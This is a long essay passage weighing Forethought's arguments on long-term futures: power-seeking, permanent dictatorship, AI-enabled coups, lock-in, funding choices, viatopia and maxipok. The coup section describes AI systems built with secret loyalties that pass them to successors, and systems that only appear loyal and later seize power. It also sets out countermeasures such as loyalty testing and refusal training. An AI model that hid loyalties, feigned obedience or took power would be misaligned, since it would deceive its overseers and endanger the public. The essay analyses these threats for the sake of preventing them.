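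A reader commenting on *An even deeper atheism* noted that when the population grows from 800 million to 8 billion, an average person's share of power falls by 90%, but doubted that people are worse off for it. This is a good point if people want prosperity, since a larger population can produce more for everyone. It is less reassuring to someone who wants as many galaxies as possible, because more people don't create more galaxies.

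### Reasons to cooperate

*How to Make the Future Better* gives three further arguments against seeking power to promote one's own values. The practical one is that people succeed more often when they pursue something others also want, since they can build coalitions, whereas people who openly seek power attract distrust. That distrust is reasonable because, until they have power, people who seek it to do good behave much like people who want it for selfish reasons.

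The second argument concerns how to choose when many others face the same decision. If you did not know which person you would be, you would rather make everyone better off than enlarge one person's share, and MacAskill thinks people should often act as if they did not know. He cites Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013), which argues that trying to change society's long-term values would not be especially desirable even if it worked. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends similar reasoning to distant civilisations, through the kind of evidential cooperation that Davidson and colleagues also consider.

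This argument matters most if there is no convergence. Suppose an agreement between people with different values would give each of them a hundred times as much of what they value, and your work would make the agreement one in 10,000 more likely. By your own standards, that work would achieve far less than a hundredfold rise in your own power. But it would also improve the prospects of billions of other people by their own standards, whereas they cannot all increase their share of power a hundredfold, since the shares must add up to one. Someone who cares only about their own values, and thinks their choice has no connection with anyone else's, could accept all this and still seek power.

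A more direct reason for that person to hesitate is that they may not be able to trust themselves with power. *How to Make the Future Better* lists several ways that gaining power could defeat the purpose of seeking it. The person might give in to temptation, surround themselves with people who never disagree, or come to hold different values. They might also be wrong about their motives from the start, because evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then used it for themselves.

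The case for seeking power is strongest if people's values diverge as they reflect, but then a person's own values may also drift over a lifetime of gaining power. The future self who holds that power might be little better than a stranger by the person's present standards.

Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* adds a moral objection that does not depend on any calculation. The essay describes a liberal society with a minority who are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but liberal norms give them no right to take over the paperclip makers' homes and put the resources to better use, even if they become powerful enough to do so. Carlsmith thinks we should give some weight to what other beings want, even when their values differ from ours. Preventing torture or other serious harm can justify interfering, but improving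 on someone else's use of resources cannot. This rules out taking power by force or fraud, but not earning it fairly.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith also notes that people with different values already live together because no one has complete control. Because of checks and balances, nobody has to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. Good people still need enough power to protect themselves and what they value, but they don't need to rule everyone else.

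MacAskill agrees that seeking influence is sometimes right. He does not consider the arguments in *How to Make the Future Better* decisive, and he notes that the movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights all had to build influence for decades before they could change society. In a footnote, he warns that well-meaning people can be too trusting towards bad actors. He prefers institutions that spread power widely and methods, such as public argument, that work better for people who are right.

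The calculation also leaves out influence that people seek to help everyone. A person who became a hundred times as influential might be able to do far more to prevent a catastrophe, so gaining influence could be the best plan even if broad convergence is certain. The objections above apply mainly to people who want power so that their own values prevail.

*Convergence and Compromise* acknowledges in a footnote that the calculation fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. Suppose someone holds a ten-thousandth of the world's power and could increase it tenfold. On the essay's proportions, the future's value to them would rise from 0.1% to 1% of what it would be under their full control. To gain as much under broad convergence, they would have to raise the chance of survival by 9 percentage points. The calculation therefore gives the least reason for restraint to the people whose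 pursuit of power would be most dangerous, so the case for their restraint has to rest on the other arguments.

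## A permanent dictatorship: why autocracy matters so much to this debate

Someone who is already very powerful and ignores every argument for restraint could cause the kind of disruption that Shulman wants people to prevent. In his comment on the summary by MacAskill and finm, he gives a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship", under either a human or an AI, as his example of a catastrophe that could spoil an otherwise good future.

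The example suits his argument because one event would spoil every factor at once, since decisions about population, digital minds and distant galaxies would all depend on one person. A dictator could also undo all the forces that make a world non-fragile, because a dictator can ignore good advice, has nobody to bargain with and decides how to spend the wealth. A free society that mistreats its digital minds can still notice and correct the mistake, but under a ruler who tolerates no criticism, the mistake may last as long as the regime.

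How much value a dictatorship destroys depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. In a world that was certain to reach the optimum, a worthless dictatorship destroys the whole value of the future. In a world with ten independent, uniform factors, the expected value of the future is only about 0.001 of the optimum, so the same dictatorship destroys about a thousandth as much. The exception is a regime that makes the future worse than extinction, for example by filling galaxies with suffering. That would do enormous harm in any world, so preventing it could be a priority even for someone sure that our world was fragile.

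### Why one ruler might do better than many

MacAskill spends much of *How to Make the Future Better* arguing for spreading power widely, but he also gives an argument against it. That argument starts from the fact that the expected product of factors is higher when the factors are correlated.

For example, suppose two factors each have an even chance of scoring 1 or 0. If they are independent, both score 1 a quarter of the time, so their expected product is 0.25. If they always match, both score 1 half the time, and the expected product rises to 0.5.

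MacAskill calculates in a footnote that with five uniform factors, the expected value is 1/32 (0.031) if the factors are independent and 1/6 (0.167) if they are perfectly correlated. Under perfect correlation, every factor has the same score U, so the future is worth U^5, which averages 1/6.

A single decision-maker could produce this correlation, because someone with good values and good judgement might get everything right. MacAskill concludes that one ruler could be better than many, even if the ruler does somewhat worse on each factor on average. For example, suppose the ruler's five scores are always equal to one another and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, so that they average 0.4 instead of 0.5. The expected value is 0.8^5/6, or about 0.055, still well above the 0.031 for independent decision-makers. Independent decision-makers would do better only if the cap fell below about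 0.72.

MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but he cites the "terrible track record" of centralised power and wants people to investigate further before acting on it. A single ruler is also a large gamble, which the averages don't show. Even with no cap on the scores, half of all rulers would produce a future worth less than 0.031, and the best tenth would account for nearly half of the expected value. With the cap, no ruler could produce a future worth more than 0.33.

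The argument also depends on multiplying the five scores. If the future's value is their average instead, its expected value is 0.5 however correlated they are. The argument also needs the scores to vary widely. If each lies between 0.8 and 1, perfect correlation raises their expected product only from 0.59 to 0.61.

### Consistent rulers and whimsical ones

A more serious problem is that putting one person in charge doesn't guarantee that the scores will be correlated. A dictator might protect animals, treat digital minds as toys and cover other planets with statues. If a whimsical ruler's five scores are independent and each capped at 0.8, the expected value is 0.4^5, or 0.010, about a third of what independent decision-makers achieve without the cap. To prefer a dictatorship, someone would need to be at least 47% confident of getting a consistent ruler instead of a whimsical one.

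Free institutions can also make the factors more correlated, because good evidence, honest debate and reliable advice help people decide about both population and digital minds. Suppose a free society is equally likely to reason well or badly. Each factor's score is uniform between 0.5 and 1 if the society reasons well, and between 0 and 0.5 if it reasons badly. Each score is still uniform between 0 and 1 overall, but the expected value of the product is 0.119. The table compares the illustrations.

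| Who decides | Average score on each factor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Many people, independently | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Many people who share good or bad reasoning | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| One consistent ruler | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| One consistent ruler, scores capped at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.055 |
| One whimsical ruler, scores capped at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.010 |

On these figures, a free society with shared reasoning does more than twice as well as the consistent ruler with capped scores. The uncapped ruler does better still, but only if one person can decide each issue as well as a whole society would.

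All these figures assume that no future is worse than extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth essay in the series, MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment. A 2.2% chance of creating a future worth −1, as bad as a perfect future is good, would erase the advantage that the consistent ruler with capped scores has over independent decision-makers.

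One reader of MacAskill's proposals doubted that the selection would make dictators so much worse than average. Seizing power with AI might take more technical foresight and less skill at dominating people than earlier dictators needed, and the reader did not think highly of the average person's values either. The doubt is reasonable, but a dictator would still be someone willing to take power from everyone else, and 2.2% is a modest chance of disaster to expect from such a person.

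### Losing the people who are right

A small ruling group may also contain nobody with the right moral view. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds it and would act on it. A junta of 100 people, if randomly drawn from humanity, would have about a 10% chance of including even one such person. A random group of 10,000 would almost certainly include some.

Autocracy matters to this debate because of trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the right view, everyone else produces nothing of value, and value is proportional to resources. A randomly chosen dictator has a one in 1,000 chance of holding the right view, so the expected value of the future is 0.001. If everyone instead gets an equal share of resources and nobody trades, the people with the right view control a thousandth of the total. The future is again worth 0.001, so without trade, dictatorship and equality are equally good in expectation.

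Trade makes shared power better than dictatorship when the two would otherwise be equally good. If everyone else would be content with the Milky Way, the minority with the right view could trade for all the other galaxies, and the future would be close to the best possible. A dictator with the wrong view has no reason to trade with people who have nothing to offer. The gain from trade could be much smaller if the majority also wanted as many galaxies as possible, but the minority would still have its own share.

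Equal shares have another advantage if value has a low ceiling and bad things elsewhere do not cancel it. A thousandth of the reachable universe contains about ten million trillion stars, which could be far more than a mostly-great future requires. If so, a free society would almost certainly reach such a future, whereas a random dictator would still have only a one in 1,000 chance.

### Could a dictator find and pursue the good?

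Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a "surprising number of readers" of earlier drafts were more hopeful than this, and thought a mostly-great future could be fairly likely even if one dictator ruled the world. They believed that, under favourable conditions, the dictator would discover what is truly valuable, come to want it and largely succeed in creating it. Superintelligent advisers could help, and a ruler who never died would have a very long time to learn.

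In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or later give up power. But he thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect at length, because moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to answer objections. A dictator would not face that pressure and could avoid opposing views altogether.

The reader who questioned the selection of dictators also objected that AI systems may become so persuasive that they ruin public debate in free societies too, while a wise ruler could deliberately set up new ways of making moral progress. *How to Make the Future Better* acknowledges part of this danger, warning that AI could produce sophisticated arguments for false claims faster than people could check them. So free debate doesn't guarantee progress. But relying on a ruler works only if the ruler is already wise enough to want correction, and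 a free society can try many ways of improving its debates.

The hopeful view also assumes good conditions, including that no early event makes a mostly-great future impossible. A dictator might cause such an event. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealous dictator could use this ability to become permanently certain of a religion or ideology, and would then never change their mind, even with unlimited time to reflect.

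If dictators do tend to find the good, Shulman's example is somewhat weaker, because who rules matters less the more strongly all minds converge on the right view. Suppose the optimum is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. If a free society has a 90% chance of reaching the optimum and a dictatorship has a 60% chance, replacing the free society with the dictatorship lowers expected value by 0.3. If the dictatorship's chance is only 10%, it lowers expected value by 0.8.

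Shulman's argument is therefore strongest if convergence comes from people reasoning and bargaining with one another, rather than from what one intelligent mind would discover alone. He also specifies a dictatorship that "does crazy things or has a very bad starting point", which leaves open that other dictators might do less harm. This makes his example more convincing, but a dictatorship of that kind is less likely than dictatorship in general.

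### How AI could make a coup easier

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can limit a ruler's power by refusing. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit. A leader whose AI systems could do all these jobs would no longer need many willing supporters, even in an established democracy.

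Leaders might openly demand systems that are loyal to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a country that replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival. Its officials hurriedly train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice. Someone in charge of a company's AI workforce could have it build the next generation of systems to be secretly loyal to them, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually a government or an army might rely on those systems without knowing whom they served.

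Another danger is that a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves. They could then have far better strategic advice, persuasion and cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop them. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

These dangers exist whether or not developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they choose. If they can, the systems may faithfully serve a small group. If they can't but think they can, would-be dictators may rely on systems that only appear loyal, and those systems may later seize power from them. Of the two dictatorships Shulman discusses, the human one could therefore lead to the AI one.

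AI systems can already help governments control people, even when the systems are not especially accurate or advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of political regime and finds features that enable authoritarianism in all of them. These include overreliance on automation, the merging of large amounts of data, links between administrative and military systems, and gaps in oversight. The findings show that democracies can build some of the tools of repression without intending to become autocracies. They are much weaker evidence about permanent rule, which would require a regime to survive every later attempt to change it.

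### How a regime could last

Before he commented on the series, Shulman had studied permanent rule in *AGI and Lock-in*, which he wrote with Finnveden and Jess Riedel. MacAskill summarises its argument in the Forethought essay. A regime that dominated the world could write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it and give that system control of the police and army. The regime could store copies of the system in many places in case someone destroyed one. If later versions seemed to drift from their original purpose, it could reload the first version to check them, as if Americans could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

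Technology could also remove the usual reasons that regimes change. MacAskill imagines Stalin living on as a digital mind and filling the leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even a mortal ruler could design successors with the same values. A regime could also design its citizens to approve of it, and would then not need constant surveillance. A global regime would face no foreign rivals, and advanced forecasting and technology would protect it from many of the accidents that brought down earlier governments.

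One objection is that civilisation has always been changing, so the effects of any regime will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that past change is a poor guide to the future if the causes of that change stop operating. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but settles in one slot as the wheel slows.

MacAskill also argues that a regime could become permanent even if it couldn't ensure this when it took power. It might secure its position for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

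The argument works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling during each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. It has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. But if the risk also halves with each stage, the regime has an 81% chance of never falling. The mechanisms MacAskill describes give reasons to expect the risk to fall, though they do not show that it would fall this fast.

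*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. MacAskill offers such an explanation for a global regime with reliable AI enforcement, but it is less convincing for a ruler who still needs human supporters, has powerful foreign enemies or cannot tell whether the AI systems are loyal.

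A dictatorship could also be permanent without being global. MacAskill thinks star systems may be very easy to defend, in which case a regime that controlled some of them could keep them indefinitely. If value is proportional to resources and the regime held 30% of them, it could waste at most 30% of the possible value. But on some views, a single star system full of bad things is enough to keep an otherwise perfect civilisation from being mostly great. If so, a much smaller dictatorship could do almost as much damage as a global one.

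MacAskill does not claim that permanent rule is certain. He estimates that what happens this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Those events include many possibilities, such as the settlement of space, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk of dictatorship.

### Safeguards and their costs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make AI-enabled coups very unlikely. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties and limit what even senior executives can do alone. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, give legislatures and courts more oversight, and prevent any one person from directing enough military systems to stage a coup.

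These measures have drawbacks. Extra security and reviews could slow a company's research or expose it to legal risk. Sharing powerful systems widely makes it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage, but it could help terrorists or hostile states. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing the most dangerous capabilities only with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and different branches of government.

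Training AI systems to refuse orders creates a further difficulty. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that how AI systems behave when someone tries to seize power is among the most important questions about their character. A fully obedient system would help a dictator as readily as anyone else. But a system with its own aims might pursue them against its users' wishes, and developers might find it harder to tell when something had gone wrong. MacAskill called this a very important argument for obedience but was not sure it worked. A system without aims might pick up bad ones during training, so giving it broadly good aims could be safer.

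He also suggested that the US government require leading AI companies to have a constitution that sets out what their systems are meant to do. The companies would have to give the government strong evidence that the systems comply with it and have no hidden goals. He thought this would greatly reduce risk without imposing massive costs. How much it reduces risk depends heavily on the quality of the evidence, because a system could behave well in tests and still have a secret loyalty.

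The hardest choice is whether to centralise AI development in one project. A single project could avoid a dangerous race, spend more on safety and better protect its systems from theft. But it would have no equally capable rival to check its work, and the government and army might depend on it completely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Someone worried mainly about extinction might reasonably accept more centralisation than someone worried mainly about dictatorship.

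Countries face a similar problem abroad. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that democracies could speed up their own AI development, restrict exports to autocracies and protect their systems from theft. These policies might stop an autocracy from dominating the world, but they could also fuel an arms race. And a dominant democracy might become autocratic once its leaders no longer needed human workers or soldiers. MacAskill therefore also considers multinational projects, and credible promises by the leading country to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty.

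A determined leader might remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this but reply that a leader acting alone could not remove others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Safeguards might also keep a leader from seeing a clear opportunity to seize power. As long as nobody knows who would end up in control, even powerful people have a reason to support rules that would protect them from one another.

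Even good rules could become a problem if AI systems enforced them forever. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a more recent precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But expiry dates apply to safeguards too, so a law that stopped one person from commanding a robot army would lapse if that person could block its renewal.

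## A funder choosing between survival, single factors and broad factors

Safeguards against dictatorship compete for money with other ways of improving the long-term future. Suppose a funder can choose between three kinds of project. Survival projects reduce the risk of extinction, for example by preparing for engineered pandemics. Single-factor projects aim to get one thing right, such as the rights of digital minds or the rules for claiming resources in space. Broad projects aim to improve many factors at once, perhaps by building AI tools that help people reason, changing how groups make decisions or putting responsible people in charge.

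In Forethought's main example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so one more percentage point of Surviving adds 0.001 to the expected value of the future and one more point of Flourishing adds 0.008. Survival work therefore matches flourishing work only if the same money buys eight times as many percentage points. If the worlds that need saving are mostly badly run, as in MacAskill and Trammell's example, the money must buy about 40 times as many.

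But a funder can only pay for things like treaties, software and salaries, and has to guess how many points of Flourishing they will add.

### Space law, digital minds and AI advisers

MacAskill lists many projects in *How to Make the Future Better*, but warns that he has not examined them deeply and that some may do harm. One concerns space. He thinks it reasonably likely that whoever grabs resources there first will keep them indefinitely. A new space law or treaty could make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Few people care about distant stars yet, so such a clause might meet little resistance. Governments will also soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, which could set a precedent.

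A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that such work could succeed, because a dominant country could ignore a treaty and companies or governments could override it later. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold. He said some policies don't depend on such treaties, but gave no examples. He also did not think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

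Rights for digital minds are harder still, because nobody knows which rights would be best. MacAskill says he has no good answer. As a first step, he suggests encouraging more AI companies to hire AI welfare staff, as Anthropic has. He expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, since the owners profit from the systems' work. But granting too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to keep control. For now, a grant in this area would mostly pay people to work out which rights would be best before customs or laws become fixed.

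MacAskill's proposals for broad projects include an independent agency that would rate AI models on how well they help users think. It could test whether a model is accurate, whether it can detect when its answers are made up, and whether people understand an issue better after using it. He also suggests that donors pay for AI systems to research the big strategic questions facing civilisation as soon as the systems are good enough. Donors could spend very large sums on this quickly, because most of the money would go on computing power.

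A single organisation could start either of those projects without anyone's permission, but it couldn't reform collective decisions that way. Researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate. Approval voting, for example, lets people support as many candidates as they like. Yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted much of this research, and he thinks this is because new rules change who holds power. This discouraging record is some of the firmest evidence he offers about how tractable any of these projects are.

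### Guesses about tractability

In the *Supplement*, MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel out. Since they also estimate that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem, an extra dollar would be about 100 times as useful there. They don't claim that much, and they are right to be cautious, since they call tractability their least certain estimate.

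A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI alignment research by itself, whereas rules about AI rights or space usually need governments to agree. People also badly want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe killing them all by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about the best use of distant galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell expect this lack of concern to keep Flourishing neglected, but they acknowledge that it also makes progress harder. Warning people about a danger may be easier than persuading them to care about something new.

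One argument for optimism is that tractability varies less than people might think. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, one doubling solves the whole problem, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. Most solvable problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range. This won't convince someone who doubts that Flourishing is solvable at all.

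MacAskill and Trammell give more weight to the history of AI safety. They were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and donors had almost nowhere to send money. After years of research and the founding of new organisations, there are now dozens of good places to work or donate. The example shows that early scepticism can be wrong, but it is a single case, and people remember the fields that succeeded. The progress also took many years. MacAskill and Trammell think work in the most neglected areas looks better if AI that matches humans in all areas is at least three years away. They name the risk of finishing too late as one of the strongest objections to their case.

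### Which project suits which world

Tractability aside, the best choice depends on how fragile the world is. Suppose the same grant could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, raise one factor's average score by 10%, or raise every factor's average score by 2%. Suppose also that the world is either non-fragile and reaches the optimum, or has a value equal to the product of several uniform factors. The table shows how much each project would raise expected value, with Surviving at 80%.

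| Chance that the world is non-fragile | Factors if it is fragile | One point of survival | One factor 10% better | Every factor 2% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.0090 | 0.00025 | 0.00026 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.0090 | 0.000008 | 0.000017 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.00041 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.00011 | 0.000077 | 0.00017 |

If convergence is likely, survival work does by far the most good, because the future it protects is already good. Safeguards against autocracy do well for the same reason. If convergence is unlikely and there are few factors, working on either one factor or all of them does about six times as much good as survival work. With ten factors, working on all of them does roughly twice as much good as working on one, though every gain is small.

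If the world is certainly fragile, the number of factors doesn't affect the comparison between survival and a single factor, because survival is one more number in the product. Raising survival from 80% to 81% increases the product by 1.25%, and making one factor 10% better increases it by 10%, whether there are five factors or 500. A large number of factors favours survival over single-factor work only because the world might not be fragile, which is the possibility behind Shulman's break-even calculation.

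None of the three projects makes a fragile world less fragile. Raising the chance of a non-fragile world by one percentage point adds about 0.008 in every row. If convergence is unlikely and there are ten factors, a project that raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points would beat all three. The case for broad work is therefore much stronger if AI advisers and better institutions could change how society reaches decisions than if they would only make each decision slightly better.

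Funders have another reason to support broad work if they expect little convergence but think a minority with the right moral view could trade with everyone else. MacAskill wants many moral views to keep some power, so that better arguments can win over time and people who still disagree can bargain. On this view, rules that protect minorities and enforce agreements may do more good than a campaign for any particular moral conclusion.

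### Viatopia

A funder who pays for broad projects needs some idea of where they should lead. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes aiming for a viatopia, a halfway stage at which society is on track for a near-best future. This goal does not require anyone to know what the best future looks like. MacAskill compares the builders of a viatopia to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

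MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have found most past utopias repellent and would probably find ours repellent too. Supporters of what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a larger plan. MacAskill sees much merit in this but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For instance, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

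To work out what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. A society might similarly need wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its people prefer. MacAskill adds conditions that help the society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", in which a safe society takes its time to debate what a good future would be. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources between different value systems.

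Shulman also expects wealth, bargaining and better reasoning to make a world non-fragile, so in his terms a viatopia is roughly a society that has already become non-fragile. But calling a state "on track" doesn't show that any particular list of conditions would put society on track. The conditions can conflict. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep its options open, but also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. If the founders wrote bad rules for debate, that stability would make the rules hard to change. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared the goal to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process of deliberation that left room for experiment instead of fixing an outcome. But a process can favour some conclusions over others, so designing one would not be morally neutral.

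One critic worries that groups such as Forethought will avoid asking for an extremely optimised future because it sounds strange and uncooperative. The result might be a bland compromise that is too unfamiliar for most people and still far from the best for those who want as much flourishing as possible. The critic would rather let each group do what it likes with its own share of the universe, under rules that prevent extreme suffering.

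Others reply that viatopia is an intermediate stage that leaves the final outcome open. A society in viatopia could still choose something very strange, or divide its resources as the critic proposes, which is what the grand bargain does. This answers the charge that viatopia must end in compromise, but the critic could still be right about the politics, because people who spend years making their proposals sound reasonable may become reluctant to support a conclusion that sounds unreasonable, even if the process they designed leads to it.

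### Maxipok and the value of mediocre futures

Many people who care about the long run have chosen projects using a simpler rule, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "maxipok". Under this rule, someone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

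In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this risk from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Compared with doing nothing (b), an action (x) changes expected value by

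(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

If K is 1 without the world government, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Someone following Maxipok would consider only the first term and recommend the government, although the overall change is −0.04.

The second term would hardly ever matter if almost all likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, and nothing anyone did could change this. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". Whether a funder should try to improve mediocre futures depends on whether it holds. In Adelstein's model on Bentham's Bulldog, where near-best futures have a 10% chance and all others are 1% as good, doubling the value of mediocre futures adds only 0.009 to Flourishing, about as much as raising the chance of a near-best future by 0.9 percentage points. If mediocre futures are worth 0.2 instead, making them 10% better adds 0.018,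 as much as raising that chance by more than two points.

Accepting two groups does not automatically make preventing extinction the priority. Adelstein also supposes a 10% risk of extinction. On his assumptions, eliminating that risk would do as much good as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. (He gives 1.9, which doesn't follow from his figures.) Maxipok could recommend either project, because a future permanently stuck at 1% of what was possible would also be an existential catastrophe.

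Bostrom expects two groups because many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would then achieve 90%. They reject this strong form of convergence because a powerful ruler could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.

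They also expect different groups to divide up space. If one group puts its resources to the best use and the others waste theirs, the future could be worth almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the first group's share. A reader objected that the value would vary this widely only if there were few groups. If there were a million, each with an independent 10% chance of using its territory well, the future's value would almost certainly be very close to 0.1. The main thing left to influence might then be whether humanity survived long enough to spread out. But a funder could still raise the average by improving something all the groups shared before they separated, such as their advisers or methods of moral debate.

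MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be confident of Dichotomy. If we are unsure whether it is true, the overall spread of possible values includes many futures in the middle. A defender could reply that more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, for instance because the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as typical uses. But by that reasoning, a theory on which the best use is 100,000 times as good would matter even more, and a theory on which it is ten billion times as good would matter more still. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as their stakes rise, the most extreme theory always dominates. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that something is wrong with the reply.

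In place of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. One critic answers that maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, so a case where it gives the wrong answer cannot refute it. According to the critic, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that people following some other rule would choose better overall, and they do not. Another reader notes that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to destroy the world but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

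Both replies are partly convincing. But the critics may be defending a broader rule than the one MacAskill and Assadi attack. If most harmful kinds of lock-in would destroy over 90% of the possible value, as one critic suspects, preventing them counts as reducing existential risk. A funder following Maxipok would then support much of the work on space, digital minds and dictatorship that MacAskill recommends. The two sides would disagree only about smaller improvements, such as making an already decent future 5% better.

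### Unpredictable effects and small steps

The forum critic who imagined hundreds of factors also thinks MacAskill exaggerates how well anyone can predict the effects of such work. A space treaty signed today might stop a superintelligent adviser from writing a better one later. Helping democracies could backfire if they then rushed to settle space. An event might also permanently narrow the range of possible futures without making the average future better.

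Survival work has an advantage here, because extinction clearly ends the good that humanity could do, whereas the effects of a treaty might fade or reverse. Adelstein describes sceptics as seeing us like cavemen, who could have done nothing to improve the far future on purpose. He replies that we differ from cavemen if some arrangement made soon is likely to last, as it might once AI can enforce laws indefinitely or people begin to settle space. His reply explains how our effects could last, but not how we could know that they would be good.

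MacAskill's preference for temporary rules is a better answer to the second problem, since a bad treaty that expires does less damage than a bad permanent one. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that a thorough sceptic, who thinks only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, would have to give up more than work on Flourishing. Preventing an AI takeover would lose much of its importance too, because AI systems could carry on the civilisation humans began even if every human died.

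One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* raised a related objection, accepting that we can improve the future but doubting that we should aim for the best one. They preferred to think of society as a ship already sailing through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship instead of searching for a small island. Moorhouse agreed with much of this, saying that life on board matters too and that the value of the voyage might depend partly on the route. He also thought that aiming for great futures could go badly wrong if it led people to concentrate power and hope for the best.

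The two approaches can still conflict. The participant cited *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus describes cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal. Suppose that cautious reforms would reliably raise the value of a future from 0.05 to 0.10. A more ambitious plan might produce a future worth 0.9, but would leave one worth 0.04 if it failed. The ambitious plan has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above about 7%. In a world with dozens of independent factors, its chance would be far lower, so small steps would be better. If only one or two factors were still wrong, the ambitious plan could easily be better.

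### Pausing AI now or later

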